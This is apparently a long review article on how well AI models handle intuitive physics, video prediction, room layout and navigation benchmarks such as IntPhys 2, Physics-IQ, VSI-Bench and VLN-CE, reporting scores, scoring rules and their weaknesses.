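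Ballout and colleagues next trained small classifiers on the models' internal signals. Using the output of InternVL 2.5's vision component, a classifier separated possible from impossible GRASP clips with 85.0% accuracy. In all nine open models, classifiers did worse with signals from the language component, even when the prompt stated what would make each scene impossible. The researchers conclude that the vision component captures the relevant information but the language component fails to use it. The results are good evidence that information is lost between the two components, but weaker evidence that the vision component represents physics. The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on clips from the same 16 scenes, so the classifiers could have learned visual cues specific to those scenes.

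On IntPhys 2, the same kind of classifier performed at chance with signals from either component, so the language component had no detectable information to lose. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found somewhat more information inside video generators and video encoders, where trained classifiers reached roughly 55% to 68%. Those figures are not comparable with the scores in the table, because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the test material and the models in the table were not.

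Ballout and colleagues used one frame per second, which could miss a brief event, so the models may have seen too little of each video. However, when Bordes and colleagues tried up to 120 frames per clip, most language models got worse as the number increased.

### Learning an unfamiliar rule

All these tests use ordinary physics, which a model might know from training. *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested whether models can work out a new rule from examples. It used generated videos of colliding cubes, cylinders and spheres, and some of the videos follow invented laws. In one scenario, a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass and continues at its original speed instead of passing on its momentum. In another, only red objects can pass through others.

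The model receives a few example videos, then the first frame of a new one and a multiple-choice question about what will happen. This is in-context learning, since the model's weights do not change. A model that learned from the examples would do equally well whether the videos followed real or invented physical laws.

None of the more than 13 models did this reliably. Examples improved their predictions only when the examples agreed with real physics, and even then the models had trouble applying familiar physical laws. Many also relied on the text of the examples and not the pictures. Neither prompting for step-by-step reasoning nor further training helped. These results add to those of IntPhys 2, because a model could learn to spot impossible events and still be unable to adjust to a surface or material that behaves in an unfamiliar way.

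### Physics in words

Language models do far better when physics problems are written as text. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six benchmarks of written problems to separate the models' mistakes from faulty questions, wrong reference answers and grading errors. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and examinations, only 4 of 152 apparent failures were the models' mistakes.

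Corrections to the three benchmarks written by experts raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores as follows.

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 and 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 and 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 and 54 |

The higher percentage on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, comes from removing questions, since the average number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 to 91. The reviewers had also looked for flaws only among questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, which can only raise its score. CMT-Benchmark, on the theory of solids and liquids, is stronger evidence because all but one of its questions remained. CritPt, a set of advanced problems from across physics, is also stronger evidence because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the problems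 after the reviewers had worked out their own reference answers but before they changed any wording.

Ansari and colleagues reasonably call these benchmarks nearly saturated. A model can solve advanced problems in condensed matter theory, but we can't infer from that whether it would notice a ball passing through a brick. However, the two sets of results come from different models. GPT-5.6 Sol is from 2026, and the best language model in the IntPhys 2 comparison is from 2025.

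### Scores from 2026

The IntPhys 2 scores available from 2026 come mostly from small open models, and they show no improvement. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prompted four such models directly, and they scored between 48.0% and 50.1%. Supplying descriptions and physical rules from similar training videos raised the best result to 54.0%. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented a world model that converts both clips of a pair into sequences of symbols and picks the more probable one. It scored 56.3%, while V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% a year earlier, but the difference is well within chance variation.

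There appears to be no public IntPhys 2 score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or any other leading model of 2026. The data therefore can't show how well the strongest systems now judge such clips or how fast they are improving.

Results from related tests are too scattered to fill the gap. *PhyGround* (2026) includes a generated video of two steel balls that collide and come to rest. People rated the collision 4.7 out of 5 for realism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1. For a frisbee that did not fall properly, people gave 1 and Gemini gave 5. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro described the frost on a crushed cucumber as unmoving, although a human reviewer had seen large chunks of ice break off. These individual examples don't show how often the models make such errors. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), which uses videos and human answers from the older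 benchmark Physion, reports that models can already match human accuracy on some physical reasoning from video, though they use different strategies from people.

Testing a current model on IntPhys 2 would be simple, because Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR, runs a leaderboard that scores submitted answers for the held-out clips against a private answer key.

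## Predicting how a video will continue

A model can guess when it only has to judge a clip with a yes or no. Physics-IQ, which Motamed and colleagues released in January 2025, instead requires it to generate the rest of a filmed scene. The best scores rose quickly during 2025, but since October of that year the best score from a single starting image has risen by only about five points out of 100.

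### One scene, four measurements

The benchmark's 66 scenes cover solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnetism. Motamed and colleagues filmed each scene from three angles with fixed cameras and chose the last frame a model sees by hand, so that the event is set up but has not happened. In the scene where a rubber duck interrupts a chain of dominoes, that frame shows the first domino tipped but not yet touching the second. Most models also receive a written description that does not give away the outcome.

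The scoring software makes a map of motion by marking every pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next. It then compares the generated video with the real one in four ways.

| Measure | Calculation | An error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial overlap | Area with motion in both videos at any time, divided by the area with motion in either | Dominoes beyond the duck fall |
| Spatiotemporal overlap | The same calculation for each frame, then averaged | The right dominoes fall too late |
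| Weighted spatial overlap | Compares how much motion each pixel has over the whole clip | A pendulum swings once and stops |
| Mean squared error | Average squared difference between pixel values | The dominoes change colour |

The overlap measures give a lot of credit for partly wrong events. Suppose the duck stands halfway along the chain and a model makes every domino fall. Half of the area with motion is correct, so the spatial overlap is 0.5. Two real takes of the same scene overlap by only 0.678 on average, so the model would score about 74% of the realistic maximum on this measure without accounting for the duck.

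### From overlap to a score

The original score is

⅓(S/S₂ + T/T₂ + W/W₂) − (E − E₂).

S, T and W are a model's average spatial, spatiotemporal and weighted overlaps with the first real take, and E is its average squared error. The terms with a subscript 2 are the same quantities for the second real take, so a second take scores exactly 1, or 100%. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) gives the components for a run of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 from October 2025. Its spatial, spatiotemporal and weighted overlaps were 55.5%, 33.1% and 41.4% of those between real takes, an average of 43.3%. Squared error lowered the score by half a point, to 42.8%. Squared error therefore has almost no influence on the score unless the whole picture changes, for example because the camera moves.

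The 100% mark is also somewhat too strict. Li and Wang (2026) report in *What One Sample Cannot See* that the centre camera's two takes are identical files in 14 of the 66 scenes. These pairs make real takes look more alike than they are, which lowers every model's score.

### The first results

Motamed and colleagues tested six video generators, two of them in separate versions for video and single-image input. Google's VideoPoet scored highest, with 29.5% when given three seconds of video. Runway Gen 3 had the best single-image score, 22.8%. The original Sora came last with 10.0%, partly because its videos often cut to another view, which the scoring penalises. Some scenes already worked, and VideoPoet, for example, correctly showed paint being smeared across a glass board, but it failed to show a ball dropping into a crate.

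The best-known finding is that a video can look real without being physically accurate. The researchers measured realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each scene and asking which was generated. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and 86.9% of the time for one version of Google's Lumiere. Sora was the most realistic generator but had the lowest physics score. Across all eight versions, realism and physics scores had a correlation of −0.46, which is not significantly different from zero. Without Sora, the correlation is about +0.2. Eight data points are too few to show that the two qualities are unrelated, but individual videos clearly show that realism does not guarantee physical accuracy. When a burning match entered water, Runway Gen 3 produced a photorealistic candle that appeared from nowhere and lit up.

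People's judgments broadly supported the scores. Across 200 comparisons, they found a generated video more physically plausible than the real one only three times. When they compared two models, they preferred the one with the higher Physics-IQ score in three of four pairings.

### Fast gains in 2025

Google DeepMind's *Physics-IQ* leaderboard and the Sora 2 run give the following best scores on the original scale.

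| Date | From three seconds of video | From one image |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 29.5% (VideoPoet) | 22.8% (Runway Gen 3) |
| April 2025 | 56.0% (Magi-1) | 30.2% (Magi-1) |
| October 2025 | 62.6% (Magi-1 with selection) | 42.8% (Sora 2) |

In eight months, the best score rose by about 33 points with video input (roughly 4 a month) and 20 points with image input (roughly 2.5 a month). These gains can't be meaningfully converted to odds, because the score measures overlap rather than the share of scenes a model gets right.

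The Magi-1 model accounts for most of the gain with video input. The last 6.6 points came without a new generator. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes generating several candidate videos and using V-JEPA 2 to steer and choose between them. Although V-JEPA 2 had a weak result on IntPhys 2, it could pick better continuations of the same scene.

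### Where the series breaks

Sora 2 cannot serve as a fixed reference point. With the same prompts and scoring, its score fell from 42.8% in October 2025 to 13.5% in December and 12.7% in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues repeated the test to check the drop. The original prompts now led to unwanted camera movement, and more explicit ones raised the April score to 25.3%. Comparing only the 2026 figures with earlier ones would suggest that video generation had got worse.

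The benchmark changed in June 2026. Rädsch and colleagues found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test clips and irrelevant motion in 59 of the reference videos. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a duck without giving its speed, so nobody could predict how hard it would hit. Physics-IQ Verified corrects these faults and scores each clip separately. It divides each of the four measures by its value for the real takes (inverting the ratio for squared error), caps the result at 1 and averages the four, so pixel error affects the score far more than before.

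Under the full set of changes, Sora 2's April score rose from 12.7% to 26.5%, while the open model Wan 2.2 fell from 35.4% to 32.2% and dropped from first to third of six. Because no single factor converts old scores into new ones, the Verified results belong in a separate series.

| Date | Leading system in the comparison | Verified score from one image |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sora 2 (one run, original prompts) | 40.6 |
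| June 2026 | Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| July 2026 | LingBot-Video | 40.4 |
| September 2026 | StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 |
| October 2026 | Cosmos 3 Nano with Physical Registry | 45.8 |

The July figure comes from *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026). The September figure comes from *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), which trained its model on 10,000 hours of physics-focused video and as much general footage. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) gave the generator a separate internal forecast of the scene and also chose the best of ten candidates.

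The best score rose by 11 points between June and October 2026, but most of that gain only returned it to the level Sora 2 had reached in October 2025. Over the full year, it rose by only 5.2 points. Progress with video input also looks slow. Magi-1, which led in April 2025, has a Verified score of 48.4, and the best result in October 2026 was 52.1.

Even the five-point gain is uncertain, because a test's set-up can change a score by that much. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports a score of 37.7 for the model MiniMax H3 with video input, while Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured 42.9 in *Get the Next Moment Right*. Longer prompts, reformatted by the language model Claude Opus 5, raised the score of the unmodified generator Cosmos 3 Nano from 30.2 to 37.3 with image input.

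Liu and colleagues used a language model more directly. In each round, GPT-6 Astra plans the next physical event, the generator produces a short clip of it, and software checks whether the event occurred. This raised MiniMax H3's score from 42.9 to 47.4 with video input and from 36.4 to 38.4 with a single image. A language model can therefore supply part of what video generators lack by describing what should happen, but the gains were modest.

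### Mazes and other tasks without special training

Video generators can also solve some visual problems that nobody trained them to solve. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on 62 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, giving it only a picture and an instruction. Given ten attempts at a maze on a five-by-five grid, Veo 3 produced a correct path at least once 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which was announced about five months earlier.

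A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 14% of attempts would solve 78% of mazes within ten tries (1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78). Some mazes are easier than others, so Veo 3's average success rate per attempt may have been higher, but it can't be calculated from the ten-attempt figure. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked. Because Veo rewrites prompts before it generates a video, the researchers could only test the two steps together, and some of the reasoning may have happened in text.

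*Reasoning via Video* (2025) scored newer models separately on whether they preserved the maze and whether they obeyed its rules. A language model gave the rule scores. On mazes with traps, Veo 3.1 Pro scored 82.2 for preserving the maze but 1.5 for obeying the rules, while Sora 2 scored 97.2 and 3.9. Some generators can evidently preserve a maze but still draw an illegal route through it.

### Plausible or right

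Many benchmarks have no real recording to compare a video with and instead use a judge to assess whether it looks physically plausible. *VideoPhy2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for everyday human actions. *SPAR* (2026) used *VideoPhy2*'s hard prompts and had GPT-6 Sol rate each video from one to five, once for whether it matched the prompt and once for physical common sense.

Such ratings can be far more favourable than a comparison with reality. On WorldModelBench, another judged benchmark, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 4.50 out of 5 for physical adherence, compared with 30.2 out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified. The two tests use different prompts, but they also measure different things. A judge looks for violations of physical law, and a video can contain none because the event of interest never happens. Liu and colleagues reviewed 100 videos from each of two generators and found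 that most physical failures were missing or replaced events. In one video, a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel went back onto the table.

Judges also make mistakes. Gemini, for example, gave a realistic collision of steel balls the lowest rating. One likely cause is that a judge notices a video is artificial and marks down its physics for that reason. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* addresses this by pairing each faulty video with another of the same scene that differs only in the fault. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measures positions and angles in the generated video and checks them against the relevant physical law, instead of relying on opinions. The eight models it tested produced smooth motion more reliably than correct physics.

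Comparison with one recording has the opposite weakness, because it can penalise a future that was equally likely. If a pendulum could swing left or right, a model that correctly generates each half the time will often disagree with the recording. Li and Wang show that the original Physics-IQ score rewards models for hedging. Suppose something moves in a frame with probability p, and a model that shows motion would overlap the real motion by 0.3. Showing motion then scores 0.3p on average. Showing a still picture scores 1 − p, because two frames without motion count as a perfect match. The still picture therefore scores better unless p is above 1/1.3, or about 77%.

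Blurrier videos with less motion can raise a real generator's score. CogVideoX normally refines a video in 50 steps. When Li and Wang cut that to two, objects blurred and stopped moving early, but the official score rose from 30.1% to 35.6%. Their alternative measure uses two generated videos per scene and subtracts half the distance between them from their average distance to the recording, so a model gains nothing on average by producing the same safe blur every time. By this measure, all five models they tested did worse with two steps than with the full number. The artificial gain of 5.5 points is about as large as a year's progress on Physics-IQ Verified, although Li and Wang did not test the Verified formula.

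A robot needs a video model to predict what will follow from its own action, while a film needs only a plausible future. *StrucPhysVideo* gives the example of moving a cup across a table. Sliding the cup and lifting it would both look natural on video, but if the arm's commands are for a lift, a video of a sliding cup is wrong. The difference matters most when a robot uses predictions to choose between actions. A model that always shows the cup stopping safely at the table's edge would pass many plausibility tests but fail to show that a harder push will knock it off. When the outcome is uncertain, the predicted probabilities must also be right, because a push that breaks the cup one time in three is much riskier than one that almost never does. Physics-IQ tests only part of this ability, because the models it evaluates predict what happens in a scene that someone else has set in motion.

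## Working out the layout of a room

VSI-Bench, built from videos of 288 real interiors, asks questions that people can mostly answer after walking through a room once. The best model in its first results, from December 2024, scored about 46%. GPT-5 reached 55% in 2025, and the models with published scores from 2026 have barely improved on that. On a newer test that asks for an apartment's floor plan, the best score rose by more than half between May and autumn 2026.

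### Eight types of question

Four of the eight question types ask for a number: the count of a kind of object, the distance between two objects, the size of an object, or the size of the room. The other four are multiple choice and ask which object is closest to another (relative distance), in which direction an object lies from a given standpoint (relative direction), which turns a route requires (route planning), and in what order objects first appear in the video. Yang and colleagues generated the questions automatically from 3D scans of the same rooms, except for route planning, so the correct distances and sizes come from measurements.

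Estimates in metres are rarely exactly right, so answers to the number questions can get partial credit. The scoring rule, mean relative accuracy, has ten tolerances, from 5% to 50% in steps of five points, and gives a tenth of a mark for each tolerance larger than the error. If the keyboard is 2.5 metres from the TV, an answer of 2.8 metres is 12% too high and scores 0.8. An answer of 3.2 metres is 28% too high and scores 0.5, and an answer of 4 metres is 60% too high and scores 0.

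The rule penalizes high guesses more than low ones. An answer 1.5 times too large has an error of 50% and scores zero, while one 1.5 times too small has an error of 33% and scores 0.4.

Multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong. Guessing would score 25% on relative distance and order of appearance, 28% on route planning and 34% on relative direction. The overall score is the unweighted average across the eight question types. People average 79.2%, and their poor estimates of size and distance lower that score.

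### Scores since December 2024

Several groups have tested general models on VSI-Bench in similar ways. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the benchmark's original prompts for the results below. *World2Mind* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the 400-question subset that people had answered. *SpatialMind* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores and followed the official scoring procedure.

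| Results published | Model | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 46% | Full set |
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | Full set |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 55.0% | Full set |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | Subset |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.2% | Full set |
| November 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.5% | Full set |

The best of these scores rose by about nine points in the first year and by 1.5 in the second. Qwen3-8B, a small open general model, scored 57.9%, higher than GPT-5 in the same comparison.

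This series probably understates progress in 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are cheaper than their developers' best models, and none of the comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or the Claude models of late 2026. On the three-dimensional and multi-view questions that Rasheed and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra came within five points of the human score.

The scores by type show where models remain weak.

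| Question type | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 94.3% | 46.0% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Distance in metres | 47.0% | 37.4% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| Object size | 60.4% | 68.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Room size | 45.9% | 54.4% | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Relative distance | 94.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 66.6% |
| Relative direction | 95.8% | 43.9% | 48.7% | 50.3% |
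| Route planning | 95.8% | 47.4% | 50.3% | 38.1% |
| Order of appearance | 100% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 67.8% |

The last column comes from a different paper, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little. The open model InternVL3-78B got almost the same total in both papers, 47.6% and 48.5%, but its score for distance in metres was 38.5% in one and 53.7% in the other.

All three models beat people at estimating the sizes of objects and rooms. Their scores stayed at 68% to 69% on order of appearance and about 50% on relative direction, and fell on route planning. After correction for guessing, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.25 on relative direction and 0.14 on route planning, while people score 0.94 on both. Small models trained on spatial questions do much better overall. The best of them scored 72.3%, but only 46.9% on route planning.

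### Why sizes are easier than directions

A picture alone does not determine how big or how far away an object is. In a simple camera, the height of an object in the image is

h = fH/Z,

where H is its real height, Z its distance from the camera and f the focal length, which grows as the camera zooms in. A stool 50 centimetres tall at two metres looks the same height as a one-metre object at four metres. Doubling the zoom has the same effect on the object's height in the image as halving the distance.

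Knowledge of ordinary objects resolves much of this ambiguity. In the examples Cai and colleagues examined, GPT-5 typically identified the objects first, then estimated dimensions from their usual sizes. Language models are trained on a lot of text about furniture dimensions, which may explain why they can beat people judging by eye.

A model can work out an object's distance from its usual size only if it also has a good estimate of the camera's focal length. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence*, trained a small model to locate objects in 3D. When they shrank the test images to 80% of their original size, its detection score fell from 45.7 to 24.3. Shrinking the image makes every object look smaller, so a model that assumes the original camera will place objects about 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as far away as they really are. On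 VSI-Bench, a distance estimate that is off by 25% would get half marks.

Questions about direction are also difficult because the model has to combine views from different positions into one layout, then imagine standing somewhere in it. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain its answers. In a typical mistake, the camera had panned right from the edge of a bed to a window, and the model concluded that a person walking from the door to the bed would have to turn right, when the correct turn was left. Yang and colleagues attributed about 71% of the errors in 163 wrong answers to spatial reasoning, and the rest to failures to recognise objects or to handle language and logic. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the exact share is uncertain.

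They also asked the model to place the objects in each room on a ten-by-ten grid. For neighbouring objects, the distance on the grid was right to within one square 64% of the time, but accuracy fell steeply for objects further apart. The model could apparently work out the layout of small parts of a room but not combine them, which it would need to do to work out directions and routes.

### Floor plans from photographs

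Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, tests whether an AI agent can draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its interior. The agent works through 50 apartments in sequence and can keep notes from one to the next.

The score depends mainly on which rooms connect. Half of it is the Jaccard similarity between the real plan and the drawing, which is the number of connections that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a hall has doors to a kitchen, a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom, and the agent draws the first three correctly but connects the bathroom to the bedroom. Three connections are in both plans and five are in at least one, so the similarity is 0.6. The number of doors in each room counts for 20% of the score, the overall density of connections for 10%, the number of rooms for 10%, and the total number of doors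 and the orientation for 5% each. Andon Labs then rescales the result so that a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Among the models available at the release, GPT-5.5 led with 0.362, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.265. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in autumn 2026, scored 0.586, equal to the human score. No model on the leaderboard has scored higher, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are not yet listed.

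| System | Score |
|---|---|
| People (12 apartments) | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.336 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.226 |

The two models with the latest VSI-Bench scores are far down this list. This supports the suspicion that VSI-Bench scores look flat in 2026 partly because researchers have not published results for the strongest models.

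The tie with people is less impressive than it sounds. People drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, so their average could easily have been different on the full set. They also scored well short of 1, whereas people answered nearly every layout question on VSI-Bench correctly. The scoring ignores rotations and reflections, so a mirror image of the apartment can earn full marks for its connections, even though a robot following it would turn left wherever it should turn right.

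Some of the gain may also come from general knowledge of apartments. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their notes to record how apartments are typically laid out. This is a sensible strategy, but it means a model can place a bathroom correctly without working out its position from the photographs.

Progress was also quick on MindCube, which shows a few still pictures of a scene and asks about it from viewpoints that the pictures may not cover. In the 2025 tests by Cai and colleagues, Grok 4 scored highest on a balanced set of 1,050 questions, with 63.6%, and GPT-5 scored 56.3%. A few months later, Ruan and colleagues measured 75.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 94.6% for people. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points lower on VSI-Bench.

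Models released within a few months of each other can also get very different scores. On MindCube's questions about turning on the spot, Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.0%, GPT-5.2 48.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 29.0%.

### Does reasoning in words help?

Step-by-step reasoning in text, known as chain-of-thought, has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming, but the first evidence suggested that these gains would not carry over to spatial tasks. When Yang and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step, its average score on VSI-Bench fell by about 4%. Taking a majority vote of five such answers still left the average 1.1% below its level with the original prompt. The largest losses, 8% to 21%, were on questions about object and room sizes. The same instruction raised the model's score on 500 general questions about videos from 77.2% to 79.8%, so it did not hurt the model's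 performance on video in general.

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 17 models and 13 spatial tests. Asking the models for reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. Seven of the eight models with extra training in visual reasoning scored below the models they were built from.

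One of their experiments suggests that one cause is that a long written argument gives a model more opportunities to replace what is in the image with what is usually true. They replaced every picture with a plain grey image and added the option "cannot determine", which was always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, chose it 76.4% of the time when answering directly but only 43.4% when asked to reason first. Another model, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, gave coordinates for a cave entrance in the grey image and placed it below the trees.

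The reasoning prompt hurt OpenAI's models much less. GPT-5 averaged 69.7% with the direct prompt and 69.0% with the reasoning prompt, and GPT-4o scored half a point higher with the reasoning prompt. Kancheti and colleagues note that the OpenAI models' reasoning was far shorter, at about 350 characters for GPT-5 mini compared with 3,600 for one open model. But GPT-5 normally reasons internally before it answers, whatever the prompt, so comparing its scores under the two prompts provides little evidence about whether reasoning itself helps.

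Cai and colleagues also found that reasoning prompts had mixed effects. On VSI-Bench, a reasoning prompt lowered GPT-5's score from 55.0% to 52.8% and Qwen3-8B's from 57.9% to 39.7%, but raised GPT-5 mini's by about a point. On MindCube, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by two points and lowered Grok 4's by five. On another test in the same study, some losses occurred because a few models reasoned for so long that they hit the length limit before giving an answer, which counted as wrong.

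Asking for reasoning lowered the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 and, on average, those of open models of widely varying sizes. It raised or lowered the scores of proprietary models in 2025 by about five points at most, and even the gains were much smaller than in mathematics.

### Giving the model a map

If the difficulty lies in building the layout, a map should help more than extra text. Yang and colleagues tested this on relative-distance questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 46% without a map and 56% when it drew its own map first. When it was given the true positions, it scored 66% on a 10-by-10 grid and 78% on a 20-by-20 grid. The model therefore lost a lot of accuracy working out where things were, but it still got 22% of the questions wrong when given the correct layout. The sample was probably small. The scores are all even numbers, which suggests that the test used the 50 relative-distance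 questions in the subset. If so, drawing its own map gained the model five correct answers.

World2Mind, by Ruan and colleagues, makes the map with other software and needs no further training of the language model. One program estimates the camera's position and the distance to each point in the video, and another identifies the objects. The tool combines their results into a cloud of labelled points, then describes each object, seen from above, as an ellipse with a position, size and angle. The language model receives this description as text and can also request a grid showing where the floor is clear and which way the camera moved. Because the reconstruction may contain errors, the model is instructed to compare the map with the video and resolve any conflicts.

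| Model | VSI-Bench subset, video only | With World2Mind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | 61.0% |

The largest gains were on the questions that depend most on layout. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.7% to 65.3% on route planning, and Gemini 3 Pro from 44.8% to 67.7% on relative direction. With only about 50 questions of each type, differences much smaller than these could be chance. The map did not always help. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on direction. Gemini 3 Pro lost 13.5 points on object size, probably because an imperfect reconstruction is a worse guide to a chair's size than knowing how big chairs usually are.

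In another experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 received the text of the map but no video. On object size and route planning, they scored close to what they had with full visual input. Much of the difficulty is therefore in extracting the layout from the images, which specialised vision software can partly do for them. But even the best result with a map is 18 points below the human average.

### Mental rotation

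A different kind of tool helped much less with mental rotation, a classic psychological test in which people imagine an object turning. In the version used in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026), the model sees a stack of cubes and three alternatives, and must pick the one that is not the same stack seen from another angle. People score about 79%. In 2025, the best model in the original study scored 36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and Cai and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored below chance on the same type of problem. GPT-5.2 scored 50%. Corrected for guessing, its score is 0.25, compared with 0.69 for people.

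Hayashi and Hirata then gave GPT-5.2 a program that stored each object in 3D. GPT-5.2 could send a command such as "left:30" and receive a picture of the object turned 30 degrees to the left. In principle, it could keep turning one object until it matched the other, without having to imagine anything. Over ten runs on 40 problems, it scored between 50% and 62.5%. GPT-5.4, a later model, did slightly worse with the same tool, at 45% to 52%. The models used the pictures to describe the shape in words, for example as a flat square of four cubes with a fifth attached below, and then reasoned about the description. The researchers never saw a model confirm a match by turning an object step by step.

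In one further condition, the program could reset every object to a standard orientation, so that matching objects looked identical. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%, so GPT-5.2 could compare two stacks once they were lined up. In another condition, GPT-5.2 was encouraged to view each object through a full circle, which should also have produced near-matching views. It scored only 52.5% and often failed to pick out the useful picture from a long series.

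GPT-5.2 also had trouble telling which way an object had turned. When it was shown pairs of pictures that differed by a 15-degree rotation, it named the direction correctly in one case out of six. When an object had tipped downwards, it answered "up" because the top was visible. A model cannot choose a sensible next command if it doesn't know what its last one did.

Hayashi and Hirata conclude that leading language models lack the basic visual abilities needed to use such a tool. The study used only six rotations and 40 problems, which is limited evidence for so general a claim, and it did not cover GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries. The results do show that the limitation is not inherent in transformers, the type of neural network on which language models are based. VGGT, a transformer trained specifically to recover camera positions from pictures, found the correct rotation for 41 of 80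 pairs of objects in a single step, while GPT-5.2 lined up 14 with the rotation tool and up to 12 attempts at each pair.

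## Finding the way through buildings and streets

Navigation is the embodied skill that companies use most, and robots already deliver meals and move warehouse goods without a driver. Yet some of the lowest scores on embodied benchmarks are in navigation. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra followed a single route through a simulated building in about 90% of attempts, but completed only 28.9% of instructions that named several destinations.

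### Following a route in VLN-CE

VLN-CE (vision-and-language navigation in continuous environments) places a simulated robot in a 3D reconstruction of a building it has not seen before and gives it written directions. In one example, the directions lead from a kitchen through a small living area to the bedroom on the left. The benchmark has two collections of directions, R2R (Room-to-Room) and RxR (Room-across-Room).

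*GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra sees a single picture from a forward-facing camera and has no map, coordinates or depth measurements. On R2R, the model can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees, tilt the camera or stop. A right-angle turn therefore takes six actions and a ten-metre corridor takes 40, out of a maximum of 500 steps.

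The model succeeds only if it stops on its own within three metres of the goal, measured along a path the robot could walk. Passing through the right room without stopping counts as a failure.

The success rate ignores detours, so researchers also report success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · Lᵢ / max(Pᵢ, Lᵢ)

N is the number of attempts. For each attempt, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest route and P is the distance the robot covered. In one attempt at the kitchen route, GPT-6 Astra entered a bedroom, rejected it as not matching the directions, went back to the kitchen and then found the right bedroom. It scored 0.41, which means it covered about 2.4 times the shortest distance.

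### Scores from 2022 to October 2026

The table gives the best R2R success rates by year of publication. It combines results collected by Dai, Sun and colleagues, by Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, and in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*

| Published | Trained for navigation | No navigation training |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48.0% (RecBERT) | 2.0% (LXMERT) |
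| 2023 | 59.0% (BEVBert) | none listed |
| 2024 | 61.0% (HNR) | 16.3% (NavGPT with GPT-4) |
| 2025 | 67.9% (AstraNav-World) | 35.0% (STRIDER with GPT-4o) |
| By October 2026 | 77.4% (Robostral Navigate) | 81.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

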